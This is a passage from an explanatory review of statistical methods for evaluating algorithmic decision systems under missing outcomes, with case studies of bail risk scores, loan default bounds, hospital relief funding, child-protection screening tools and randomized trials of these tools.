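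Suppose Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and a conviction adds 0.2 to the score. That input alone makes Black defendants' average score 0.10 × 0.2, or 2 points, higher. The remedy has three steps:

1. Estimate the racial gap in each input at equal misconduct potential, using the judges to correct for missing outcomes.
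2. Subtract that gap from the input for every Black defendant.
3. Fit the score again with the adjusted inputs.

Among defendants with the same potential, every input now has the same average for both races, so any linear score built from these inputs does too. In the September 2024 draft by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, a conventional score rated Black defendants 2.5 points (8%) riskier than white defendants with the same potential. The new score removed that gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome.

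The researchers call this a rare "free lunch" and attribute the gain in accuracy to the correction for missing outcomes, which the conventional score lacked. The fairness requirement does not explain the gain, because forcing the averages to be equal cannot improve the fit of a model that has the same information. The estimate of the gain also relies on the extrapolation, so an error in the curve would affect both the new score and the test of it.

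The adjusted score is calculated using each defendant's race, so it may be open to challenge under US law for treating people differently by race. A conventional score may also be open to challenge, because of its unequal impact. Arnold and colleagues describe the adjusted score's legal standing as unclear.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who does not trust the curve can report every answer that the data allow, an approach called partial identification. Rambachan and colleagues apply it to 372,346 personal loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The default rate if every applicant had taken a loan would be:

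(1/3 × 2%) + (2/3 × default rate among the unfunded)

The unfunded rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate lies between 0.7% and 67.3%. This worst-case bound needs no assumption about the missing outcomes, but it is too wide to help the bank much.

At the other extreme, the auditor can assume that funded and unfunded applicants with the same recorded characteristics would default equally often. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind to evaluate models in a population with no recorded outcomes. It combines predicted outcomes with weights, so that if the bank funds a quarter of the applicants of a certain type, each funded applicant counts as four. The result is a single number, but it is wrong if loan officers or applicants acted on relevant information that nobody recorded. For example, an applicant may have turned down the loan because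 another bank made a better offer.

Rambachan and colleagues let the auditor choose a position between these extremes by setting a limit on how much more likely an unfunded applicant is to default than a funded one with the same recorded characteristics. If the limit is a factor of 2, and the two groups have similar characteristics, the default rate among unfunded applicants lies between 2% and 4%, and the overall rate lies between 2.0% and 3.3%. In their earlier bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly varied the assumed rate at which detained defendants would miss court.

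The same calculation gives a range for a credit score's accuracy. With no unrecorded differences, the score that Rambachan and colleagues built had a mean squared error of 0.143. With a limit of 2, the error could be from 0.138 to 0.182. These figures are best read as illustrating the method, because predicting zero risk for every funded applicant would give an error of only 0.02 if 2% of them default.

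A breakdown value is how large the unrecorded differences must be to overturn a finding. The score's error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. That disparity holds unless unfunded applicants are at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. The bank can judge whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible, perhaps by checking how often unfunded applicants defaulted on other loans. But the finding also depends on the measure of accuracy. The score was slightly better at ranking defaulters above other borrowers in the lower-income group (0.616 against 0.603), and allowing a ratio of up to 1.25 was enough to make the two groups' ranges overlap.

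### Bounds from lenient judges

Chance assignment can narrow the worst-case range without fitting a curve. Every judge's defendants come from the same pool, so each judge's records give a lower and an upper bound on the misconduct rate for the whole pool. The auditor keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The lenient judge in the earlier example released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 150 of those released committed misconduct. The rate for the pool is therefore between 15%, if none of the 100 detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and 25%, if all of them would have.

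A racial gap is harder to bound because it combines several uncertain quantities. Suppose a judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants of each race, with results loosely based on the New York figures.

| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed misconduct | 30 | 36 |
| Of these, algorithm recommended release | 20 | 18 |
| Detained, although algorithm recommended release | 4 | 3 |
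| Detained, and algorithm recommended detention | 6 | 7 |
| Recommended release rate of all who would commit misconduct | 56% to 71% | 42% to 54% |

For white defendants, the rate is lowest if the six would have committed misconduct and the four would not, which gives 20 ÷ 36. The opposite case gives the highest rate, 24 ÷ 34. The racial gap therefore lies between 2 and 29 points. The auditor can conclude that the algorithm treats the two groups differently, but not by how much. If the most lenient judge released only 80 of every 100, the ranges would widen and could easily overlap, which would leave even the direction of the gap uncertain.

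Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, ask when chance assignment gives an exact answer instead of a range. In the simplest case, with two judges, the misconduct rate for everyone equals the difference in misconduct between the judges divided by the difference in releases, if the people whom only the lenient judge releases are as risky, on average, as the whole pool. They call the assumptions behind their exact result overly strong and derive bounds for when those assumptions fail.

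The methods produce very different results when applied to the same two judges, who together released 1,600 of 2,000 defendants and recorded 240 cases of misconduct.

| Method | What it assumes about missing outcomes | Misconduct rate if all were released |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, judges combined | Nothing | 12% to 32% |
| Lenient judge's bounds | Chance assignment | 15% to 25% |
| Limited difference | Detained defendants are 1 to 2 times as risky as released ones | 15% to 18% |
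| Released defendants only | Detained and released defendants are equally risky | 15% |
| Line extended to full release | Chance assignment, and the trend between the judges continues | 18.6% |
| Two-judge formula | Chance assignment, and people whom only the lenient judge releases are typical | 30% |

The three exact answers range from 15% to 30%, so an answer's precision is a poor guide to whether it is right. The bounds rule out only the 30%, because the lenient judge's records show that the rate is at most 25%. The line implies that detained defendants are about 2.2 times as risky as released ones, slightly above the limit of 2 in the third row. An auditor who reports the 18.6% could include this ratio so that people who know the court can judge whether it is realistic.

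### Comparing two systems without knowing either one's accuracy

An overseer often needs to know only whether one system is better than another, which can be much easier to determine than the accuracy of each. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* that some missing outcomes affect both systems equally and so cancel out in the comparison.

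Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients for a disease, and an algorithm would also test 300, of whom 200 are the same people. Nobody knows whether the 700 untested patients are ill, so the accuracy of each system is uncertain by 70 percentage points. The difference in accuracy, however, is uncertain by only 20 points. Neither system would test 600 of the 700, so both are right or both are wrong about each of them, and they don't affect the difference. Only the algorithm would test the other 100, and their unknown outcomes can shift the difference by up to 10 points either way. Subtracting one accuracy range from the other would give an uncertainty of 140 points, which overstates it because the systems make the same decision about those 600 patients.

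*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) extends this kind of comparison to every possible algorithm that uses the same inputs. It compares them on accuracy for each of two groups and on the gap between the groups in how often the algorithm recommends an action. An algorithm is on the accuracy-fairness frontier if no alternative does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one. Similarly, under US employment law, a hiring practice with an unequal impact can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer's needs.

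Missing outcomes affect the two accuracy measures but not the gap in recommendations. Liu, Molinari and Velez show that the auditor can check a single case, the worst for a challenger, in which every missing outcome turns out as the existing algorithm predicted. Suppose two algorithms disagree about 100 people in one group, and 80 of them have recorded outcomes. The challenger is correct for 60 of the 80 and the existing algorithm for the other 20, which puts the challenger ahead by 40. If the challenger is wrong about all 20 people with missing outcomes, it is still ahead by 20. If it is also ahead in the other group and its gap in recommendations is no larger than the existing algorithm's, it is the better algorithm whatever the missing outcomes are.

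When such a challenger exists, the method constructs the one with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy for both groups. When none exists, the existing algorithm may still be inferior, because a challenger could prove better if the missing outcomes were known. The guarantee also requires that some people of every recorded type have an observed outcome, and that both good and bad outcomes occur among them. A court that never releases defendants with a certain charge does not meet the first condition. The October 2026 draft presents the theory but does not apply it to real data, so it is not yet clear how often real decisions leave enough recorded outcomes to show that a challenger is better.

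## Using a system's own rules, randomness and faults

Unlike a judge's or doctor's decisions, those made by software using only recorded inputs have no hidden reasons behind them. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) develops a method that uses this property to estimate the decisions' effects.

Let A(x) be the probability that the algorithm recommends treatment for a case with inputs x. Among cases with identical inputs, the recommendation is independent of the potential outcomes, because it depends only on the inputs and perhaps a random number.

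Most decision software uses no random numbers, so A(x) is always 0 or 1 and identical cases always get the same recommendation. For such software, Narita and Yata extend the threshold design from a single score to many inputs.

### Neighbours with a different recommendation

Suppose a hospital's software recommends close monitoring when a patient's heart rate is above 110 and the lactate level in their blood is above 2. On a chart with heart rate on one axis and lactate on the other, the recommended patients fill a region at the top right, with a square corner where the two limits meet. Now draw a small circle around one patient and work out the share of its area in which the software would recommend monitoring. As the circle shrinks, this share approaches what Narita and Yata call the approximate propensity score:

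p(x) = lim(δ→0) average of A over all points within distance δ of x

| Patient's position on the chart | Approximate propensity score |
|---|---|
| Inside the region | 1 |
| On one of its two edges, away from the corner | 0.5 |
| Exactly on the corner | 0.25 |
| Outside the region | 0 |

With three or more inputs, the circle becomes a ball, but the definition stays the same.

A score strictly between 0 and 1 means that the software recommends monitoring for some of a patient's closest neighbours and not for others. These neighbours have almost identical inputs, and the software's recommendation depends only on those inputs. If average potential outcomes change smoothly with the inputs, which a single-threshold design also requires, the two groups of neighbours are comparable. A patient with a score of 0 or 1 has no such neighbours, so estimating the effect on that patient requires further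 assumptions.

Almost nobody lies exactly on an edge, so in practice the analyst uses a small fixed radius. A patient half a radius outside a straight edge then has a score of about 0.2, and one half a radius inside it has a score of about 0.8. The analysis has four steps:

1. Rescale every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one radius makes sense for all of them.
2. For each case, draw random points from the ball around its inputs, run the algorithm on each point and record the share that get a recommendation.
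3. Drop the cases whose share is 0 or 1.
4. Compare the remaining cases with and without a recommendation, using a regression that adjusts for the share.

The analyst then repeats the procedure with other radii, as with bandwidths. With only one input, the share rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as a case crosses the threshold, and the procedure reduces to a version of local linear regression. This version gives equal weight to all cases within the radius and fits the same slope on both sides of the threshold.

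The method is most useful for complicated models, because the auditor only has to run the algorithm, not work out where its boundary lies. Narita and Yata simulated a company that uses a model with 100 inputs to decide for 99% of its 10,000 customers and a coin toss for the other 1%. At several radii, adding the customers near the model's boundary gave smaller errors than using the randomized 1% alone, but the bias grew with the radius.

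The method also helps with some coarse scores. A decision tree may produce only three risk scores, so that no case scores close to a threshold. But if the tree's inputs are finely graded, many cases may still lie close to a boundary in the inputs. If the inputs are also coarse, such as a count of past convictions, there may be no cases close enough to compare.

### Relief money for hospitals

Narita and Yata applied the method to a US government rule that distributed $10 billion to hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital qualified if it scored at least 20.2% on a measure of how many poor patients it treated, provided at least $25,000 a year in unpaid care per bed, and had a profit margin of 3% or less. Qualifying hospitals received between $5 million and $50 million each, with more money for larger hospitals that treated more poor patients.

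The outcome was the number of beds that adults with confirmed or suspected COVID-19 occupied in the week from 31 July 2020.

| Method | Change in COVID-19 patients per extra $1 million |
|---|---|
| Direct comparison of hospitals by funding | +5.58 |
| Eligibility as an instrument, without adjustment | +3.25 |
| Eligibility as an instrument, adjusted for the approximate propensity score | −4.08 to −1.03 |

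Eligibility was worth about $14 million on average, which in the direct comparison corresponds to about 78 more COVID-19 patients per hospital. This difference probably reflects confounding, since the formula sent money to hospitals that would have had many such patients anyway. Eligible and ineligible hospitals differed greatly before Narita and Yata adjusted for the score, but after adjustment with a small enough radius, the two groups had similar finances and numbers of staff and beds. None of the adjusted estimates was statistically significant, and the results stayed close to zero until April 2021. In a later version of the study, *Algorithm as Experiment*, Narita and Yata (2024) again conclude that the money had little effect on hospitals' COVID-19 activity.

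The result shows clearly how badly a direct comparison can mislead, but it is weaker evidence about whether the money was well spent. A grant may keep a hospital open or pay its nurses without changing how many COVID-19 patients it admits. The estimate is also local, so it leaves out the hospitals in the deepest trouble, which easily met all three conditions. Narita and Yata also calculated each hospital's funding from 2018 financial reports, not from payment records.

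### When a person makes the final decision

The funding rule left little room for judgement, but a doctor who sees a recommendation can also see the patient, and may decide for reasons that are not in the data. Adjusting for the approximate propensity score does not remove the confounding from those reasons.

The recommendation itself is still as good as random among close neighbours. The auditor can therefore use it as an instrument for treatment, as in the court example, if it affects outcomes only through treatment and never makes anyone less likely to be treated. Either condition can fail. An alert may lead a nurse to check a patient more often even if the doctor changes nothing, and a doctor who distrusts the software may withhold treatment when the software recommends it.

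The second failure can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose that, in a group of patients near the boundary, the recommendation leads doctors to treat 300 patients they would otherwise have left untreated, and treatment raises each one's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. It also leads sceptical doctors to withhold treatment from 100 patients, each of whom would have gained 40 points. The recommendation adds 200 treatments but costs 10 recoveries:

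(300 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.40) ÷ (300 − 100) = −10 ÷ 200 = −0.05

In the example, the treatment appears to do harm even though it helps every patient. An auditor who doubts either condition can instead report the effect of the recommendation on outcomes, which here is a true loss of 10 recoveries. That estimate doesn't depend on either condition, and it is often more relevant to an operator who can change the software but not the doctors.

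### Logging what a system could have shown

Some systems use random numbers to make decisions. Many platforms choose content with bandit algorithms, which try out options while learning which one works best. In a common version called Thompson sampling, the software draws a plausible value for each option from its current estimate and shows the option with the highest draw. If the estimate for option B is 1 point higher than for option A, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1 point, the software shows B about 76% of the time. If the platform records that probability, an auditor can compare similar users who saw A and B.

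This is harder when a system chooses among millions of videos, or when a chatbot writes a new answer to every query. The probability of any single item is tiny, and calculating it for a large catalogue takes a lot of computation. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose that operators also log an item the system could have shown in each interaction but did not, and how likely that item was relative to the one the user saw. Each interaction then becomes a randomized experiment on one person, which Athey and colleagues call a micro experiment.

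For example, suppose an operator wants to know whether factual answers make people more likely to return to a chatbot the next day. Half of 2,000 queries are about homework and half are about relationships. Factual answers have no effect, because 60% of homework users and 30% of relationship users return whether or not they receive one. But the chatbot gives factual answers to 90% of homework queries and 10% of relationship queries. Of the users who receive a factual answer, 57% return, compared with 33% of the rest. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the type of query.

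Now suppose the chatbot drafts two answers independently each time, and a coin toss decides which one the user sees. Exactly one of the two drafts is factual for 18% of queries of each type, or 180 homework queries and 180 relationship queries. The coin toss splits each group in half:

return rate after a factual answer = (90 × 0.60 + 90 × 0.30) ÷ 180 = 45%

return rate after the other answer = (90 × 0.60 + 90 × 0.30) ÷ 180 = 45%

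The comparison correctly finds no effect, and the auditor didn't need to know what anyone asked about. If the two drafts are not equally likely to appear, the auditor weights each user by the inverse of the probability of the draft they saw. If one draft appears 75% of the time and the other 25%, a user who saw the more likely draft counts 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times, and a user who saw the other counts 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 times.

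The estimate covers only queries for which the system might have shown either kind of answer. A question the chatbot always answers with facts adds nothing to the estimate, just as a patient far from every boundary does not contribute in the previous method.

The method also does not isolate the effect of facts. Factual answers may be longer and colder in tone. Suppose the facts raise the return rate by 4 points and the extra length lowers it by 6. The method would then estimate a fall of 2 points. Athey and colleagues define their estimand as the effect of content with the feature as the deployed system produces it, including whatever tends to accompany the feature. An operator who plans to make the same system give more factual answers may need this estimate. But it would mislead an operator who could add facts without adding length, and an overseer should not read it as evidence that facts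 drive people away.

Few operators keep the necessary records. According to Athey and colleagues, technology firms do not routinely log even the probability that their system would show the item it showed. Logging one alternative takes fairly little extra work, because many recommendation systems already draw up a shortlist. For a chatbot, an analyst can often generate the alternative answer later if the operator has saved the query and still has the same version of the model.

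### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Operators sometimes accidentally vary what a system shows. If a server failed for a few random minutes each day, staff would handle some cases without a score for reasons unrelated to the cases, and an auditor could treat the failures much like a randomized trial. Most faults are less useful for this because they affect particular kinds of case.

The fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child neglect from 1 to 20, was of this kind. When a call came in, the software fetched the family's records, but some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with several past reports could appear to have none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly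 correct, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, obtained the score screeners saw and the score the software should have shown. They compared families with similar displayed scores. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, they would investigate these families equally often, whatever the correct score was.

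| What the screener saw | Correct score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same or lower | around 30% |
| Flag for mandatory investigation | All families with the flag | 66% |
| Flag for mandatory investigation | Too low for a flag | 57% |

Screeners therefore followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, even for flagged families, whose reports they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss. But they had not ignored the tool altogether, since the share investigated among families whose correct score called for a flag rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it.

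The most likely reason is that screeners had other information from the call and could still open the correct records in the county's database. But the figures do not show that anyone noticed an error. A screener who never looked at the score and relied on the call and the records would also investigate more of the families whose displayed scores were too low, because those families had more in their records.

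### Why the fault was not a fair lottery

An overseer would also want to know how much harm a wrong score does. This requires a different comparison, between families with the same correct score when the system displayed a wrong score for only some of them. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova made this comparison in a 2022 follow-up, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which covers 10,946 reports from after the launch. They adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the screener.

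The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for families whose scores were too low than for correctly scored families. A score that is too low should make an investigation less likely, or have no effect if screeners fully make up for the error, so the low scores are unlikely to have caused the increase. The families with low scores were probably in more danger than even their correct scores indicated. Once investigated, they were also much more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened.

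Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the fault was random by training models to predict the error from families' recorded characteristics. The models did substantially better than guessing, so the fault was not random. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that exposure to the fault was associated with race. Auditors who hope to use a fault as a natural experiment could run the same prediction test.

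As a result, the study shows that screeners did not blindly follow the score, but it does not show how much wrong scores swayed them. Screeners investigated wrongly flagged families less often than other flagged families, but apparently more often than unflagged families with similar correct scores. This is the clearest sign that wrong scores swayed screeners, and both patterns would appear if they gave the flag some weight but did not always follow it. However, the follow-up contains only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so their 57% investigation rate has a margin of error of about 15 points and does not differ reliably from the 66% for all flagged families.

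The estimate would have been better if the county or the researchers had managed to reproduce the fault, but neither did. Researchers could then have run the faulty software on reports from before the launch, when screeners saw no scores. Suppose that before the launch, families the faulty software would have scored wrongly were 20 percentage points more likely to be investigated than others with the same correct score, and that this gap fell to 12 points once screeners saw the wrong scores. The wrong scores would then have lowered these families' investigation rate by 8 percentage points.

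De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners compensated well for the tool's errors because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experienced screeners did this better than newer ones, which is mildly reassuring for agencies with high staff turnover.

### Scores that appeared only in the morning

A technical limitation in another county's software looks closer to random assignment. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score for child protection reports on 16 December 2021. Small teams met each morning and afternoon to decide which reports needed a response, but the county's case management system could display the score only in the morning sessions. Vaithianathan also helped build the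 Allegheny tool.

If reports reached the two sessions at random, the afternoon session would show what teams decide without a score. The study's post-launch data allow a partial test of that assumption.

| | Afternoon, no score | Morning, score available |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk score, calculated for all | 11 | 11 |
| Very low risk | 30% | 27% |
| Very high risk | 18% | 16% |
| Child recorded as White | 47% | 51% |
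| Report from medical staff | 18% | 15% |
| Parental substance abuse alleged | 21% | 19% |
| Team sent the report on for a response | 37% | 48% |

The average scores match, but the other background characteristics in the table differ by more than chance would explain. These differences are small, though, and the different mixes of risk levels cannot account for the 11-point gap in decisions. Based on the study's estimates of how often teams respond at each risk level, the mixes would produce a gap of only about 0.6 points.

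The rest could be an effect of the score or of differences not shown in the table. Supervisors and caseworkers signed up for sessions that suited their schedules, so stricter people may have preferred mornings. On quieter days, reports that a morning team had no time for could move to an afternoon team. Either pattern could produce a gap even if nobody saw a score.

A difference-in-differences comparison would subtract the gap between morning and afternoon response rates that existed before the launch. If the morning rate had always been 15 points higher, the score lowered it by 4 points. If the old gap was 5 points, the score raised it by 6. The study's methods section describes this comparison, but its limitations section explains that unreliable timestamps ruled it out by making it impossible to separate morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period. Nobody can therefore check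 whether the two sessions' response rates moved in parallel before the launch, or how far apart they were.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced responses to low-risk reports and that its effects faded. Their estimates depend heavily on whether they measure the effect of having the score available or of using it. The person leading the session decided whether to use it. The figures below come from their models with the most adjustments.

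| Risk level | Effect of the score's availability on responses | Effect of using the score |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | −9.1 points |
| Medium | −2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| High | +4.8 points | −4.2 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | −1.7 points |

A score that nobody looks at should not change a decision, so the two columns should at least have the same sign. They differ in sign for high-risk and very high-risk reports. Sampling error could explain some of the disagreement, since many of the standard errors are between 2 and 4 points. The second column is probably also confounded, because session leaders may have consulted the score mainly for reports they found difficult.

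Haim and Vaithianathan also compared reports on either side of the four points on the scale where the display changed colour. This comparison does not rely on the time of day. Where orange turned to red, teams responded to more reports and opened more formal investigations. Where the label changed from very low to low risk, teams unexpectedly responded to fewer reports. The other two changes had no clear effect on how often teams responded.

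## Comparing these studies with randomized trials

The designs described so far rely on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data, such as parallel trends or smooth outcomes at a threshold. Researchers can check how often these assumptions lead to wrong estimates through within-study comparisons, which estimate the same effect twice, first from a randomized trial and then without the trial's control group. The results are fairly encouraging, but they come mostly from education and job training. For decision systems, researchers have to compare a trial of one tool with an observational study of a similar tool used elsewhere, which is a looser check.

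### Estimating one effect twice

Suppose a trial offers tutoring at random to pupils with test scores from 0 to 100. An analyst deletes the untutored pupils who scored below 40 and the tutored pupils who scored 40 or more. The remaining data look as if the school had tutored everyone below 40 and nobody else. The analyst then estimates the effect at 40 with a regression discontinuity and compares it with the trial's estimate for pupils near 40:

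bias = (estimate without randomization − trial estimate) ÷ standard deviation of the outcome

*The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Chaplin, Cook and colleagues, 2018) covers 15 studies that compared regression discontinuity with randomized trials at the same threshold. The average bias was less than 0.01 standard deviations. If an outcome occurs in 20% of cases, its standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so a bias of 0.01 standard deviations is 0.4 percentage points.

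An average error near zero can result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out, so an auditor with a single study needs to know how far off individual estimates can be. Chaplin and colleagues found that the errors varied substantially, especially in small samples and in analyses that assumed a fixed formula for the curve.

Some of that variation is noise. If the trial estimate has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, the threshold estimate has a standard error of 0.10, and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11. One pair in twenty would differ by more than 0.22 standard deviations even if neither method were biased. When the researchers allowed for noise by pulling each study's result towards the others, every threshold estimate fell within 0.07 standard deviations of its trial. For an outcome with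 a 20% rate, that is 2.8 percentage points. A bias of that size would not account for the 10-point reduction at Stanford Hospital, where the wide confidence interval is a bigger concern.

Designs without a threshold do less well. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 within-study comparisons and asked whether each design had any of three features:

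- a measure of the outcome from before the programme
- a comparison group from the same local area
- background data on at least four subjects, such as demographics and income

Both the average bias and its spread shrank as designs added these features. With all three, the chance that an estimate fell within 0.10 standard deviations of the trial result was 59% to 83% in the more cautious analysis and 86% to 100% in the other. The study of the Kaiser Permanente rollout resembles this stronger design because it compared hospitals in one region, adjusted for lasting differences between them and had detailed patient records. But for an outcome with a 20% rate, 0.10 standard deviations is 4 percentage points, which is more than the entire fall in detention in Travis County of about 3 points.

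It's also unclear how well these results apply to decision systems. Of the 39 comparisons, which reused only 25 trial datasets, 24 concerned academic achievement and two concerned health. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) found only seven school programmes for which anyone had compared a trial with matching or statistical adjustment. Neither collection includes a test of using judges as instruments. Unlike a tutoring programme, a risk score affects people through a professional, who may use it differently from one month to the next.

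### Trials in child protection, bail and schools

Researchers have run randomized trials in three of the fields covered in earlier sections. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested a risk score for child protection workers in a Colorado county. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first results of a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Getting students on track for graduation* (Faria, Sorensen and colleagues, 2017) tested a school early warning programme in the Midwest.

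| Field | What the trial randomized | Main trial result | Nearest estimate without randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Households, with 4,681 children | Index of harm from hospital records fell by 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.10) | Allegheny County: racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points |
| Bail | Hearings, 1,891 in the interim data | Agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points; no detectable change in new crime | Kentucky: lenient bail rose by 4.6 to 6.2 points near the threshold |
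| Schools | 73 high schools, with about 36,000 students | Chronic absence and course failures fell after one year | Wisconsin: high-risk label changed on-time graduation by +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) |

The two studies in each row estimate different effects. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in a within-study comparison, and they can disagree even if neither is biased.

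### Child protection with hospital records

The Allegheny studies could not show whether the tool made children safer, because they measured safety by the agency's own decisions. Grimon and Mills instead linked children to statewide hospital records. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would place a child in foster care, but only for households in the treatment group, not the control group. Teams consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available, and they were not required to investigate reports with high scores.

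Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child, though the confidence interval just includes zero (p = 0.07). The harm index, which combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit, also fell, but the change is barely significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance but not the index. A simple count of relevant visits gives p = 0.10. All six components improved, so a benefit is likely, but its size is uncertain.

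The overall investigation rate did not rise. Workers apparently sent investigators to more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not.

Racial gaps in investigations narrowed in both the Colorado trial and the Allegheny study, but the change came at opposite ends of the score scale. In Colorado, the tool sharply reduced investigations of Black children with below-median scores, whom workers without the tool had investigated far more often than other children with similar scores. In Allegheny, the gap narrowed most among families with scores of 18 to 20, where investigation was the default. Different rules could explain this difference, but if so, the trial does not confirm the Allegheny mechanism. The trial also included only 170 Black children. It cannot be used to check the Allegheny estimate for removals, because it had only about a 20% chance of detecting even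 a 15% change in them.

This trial was randomized but still had mistakes in its implementation and analysis. A coding error made some families' chance of receiving the tool depend on the number of siblings, so the analysis has to adjust for family size. The tool was also available for 80 children in the control group because their families had changed. An earlier version of the paper reported highly significant evidence that the tool reduced disparities in children's health. The 2026 version attributes that result to a problem with a software command, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

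The unit of randomization also matters. Grimon and Mills kept each family in its original group whenever someone reported it again. In a trial of a similar tool, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) randomized teams by day, so a family could switch groups with each new report. If half the teams have the tool, a control family with two further reports has a 75% chance of being scored at least once. The two groups therefore end up with similar treatment, which makes long-term effects hard to measure.

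### A bail trial in which little seemed to happen

In Dane County, a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. If the number was even, the judge at the first hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. The printout recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no payment. Judges chose a signature bond in 74.8% of hearings without the PSA and 74.4% with it, so the tool appeared to have almost no effect.

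That average combines two changes that cancel out. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed the same interim data and counted how often decisions matched the recommendation, including in hearings where the judge did not see it.

| Recommendation | Decisions that matched, PSA hidden | Decisions that matched, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
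| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All hearings | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The PSA led to more cash bail for some defendants and less for others. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in the final results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 58% received a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it. Yet 27% of all defendants committed a new crime without the PSA and 28% with it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

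Griffin and colleagues suggest that the scores separated high-risk from low-risk defendants poorly in this county, and that bail itself prevented little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after one bail decision but not after another. If the PSA changes 6% of decisions, and 5% of the defendants affected respond to bail, then:

largest possible change in misconduct = 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 points

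A trial would need more than 300,000 hearings in each group to detect a change that small. So the finding on crime is better evidence about bail in Dane County than about whether judges use risk scores.

The Kentucky estimate of 4.6 to 6.2 points is close to Dane County's 5.6 partly by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. Kentucky's figure is for lenient recommendations near a threshold. The most comparable Dane County figure is the rise of 3.4 points for signature bonds, which has a margin of error of about 4 points. The recommendations were also more lenient than judges' own decisions in Kentucky and stricter in Dane County. Kentucky's law recommended leniency in about 90% of cases, far more often than judges had granted it. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of Dane County hearings, while judges on their own imposed it in 25%. Judges who were similarly willing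 to follow recommendations could therefore release more people in Kentucky but leave the total unchanged in Dane County.

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* studied the same tool in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, without randomization. It found that the county released more defendants and saw no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The trial also found no rise in crime, but it did not find an increase in releases. The increase in Mecklenburg includes the effect of other policy changes, and the PSA there replaced an earlier risk score rather than unaided judgment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that such tools have changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

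### Why two studies disagree about judges and tools

The studies conflict more sharply over whether the tool would do better alone. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of judges in the city they studied did worse than the tool, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would do worse than the Dane County judge. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so they calculated bounds on its performance. The PSA's error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for missed court dates and new violent crime. A large language model they tested in the judge's place also did worse, though that result dates from 2024.

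The two studies define a worse decision differently. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, which removes differences in strictness. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged and counted one error for each unnecessary cash bail and one for each signature bond given to someone who then misbehaved.

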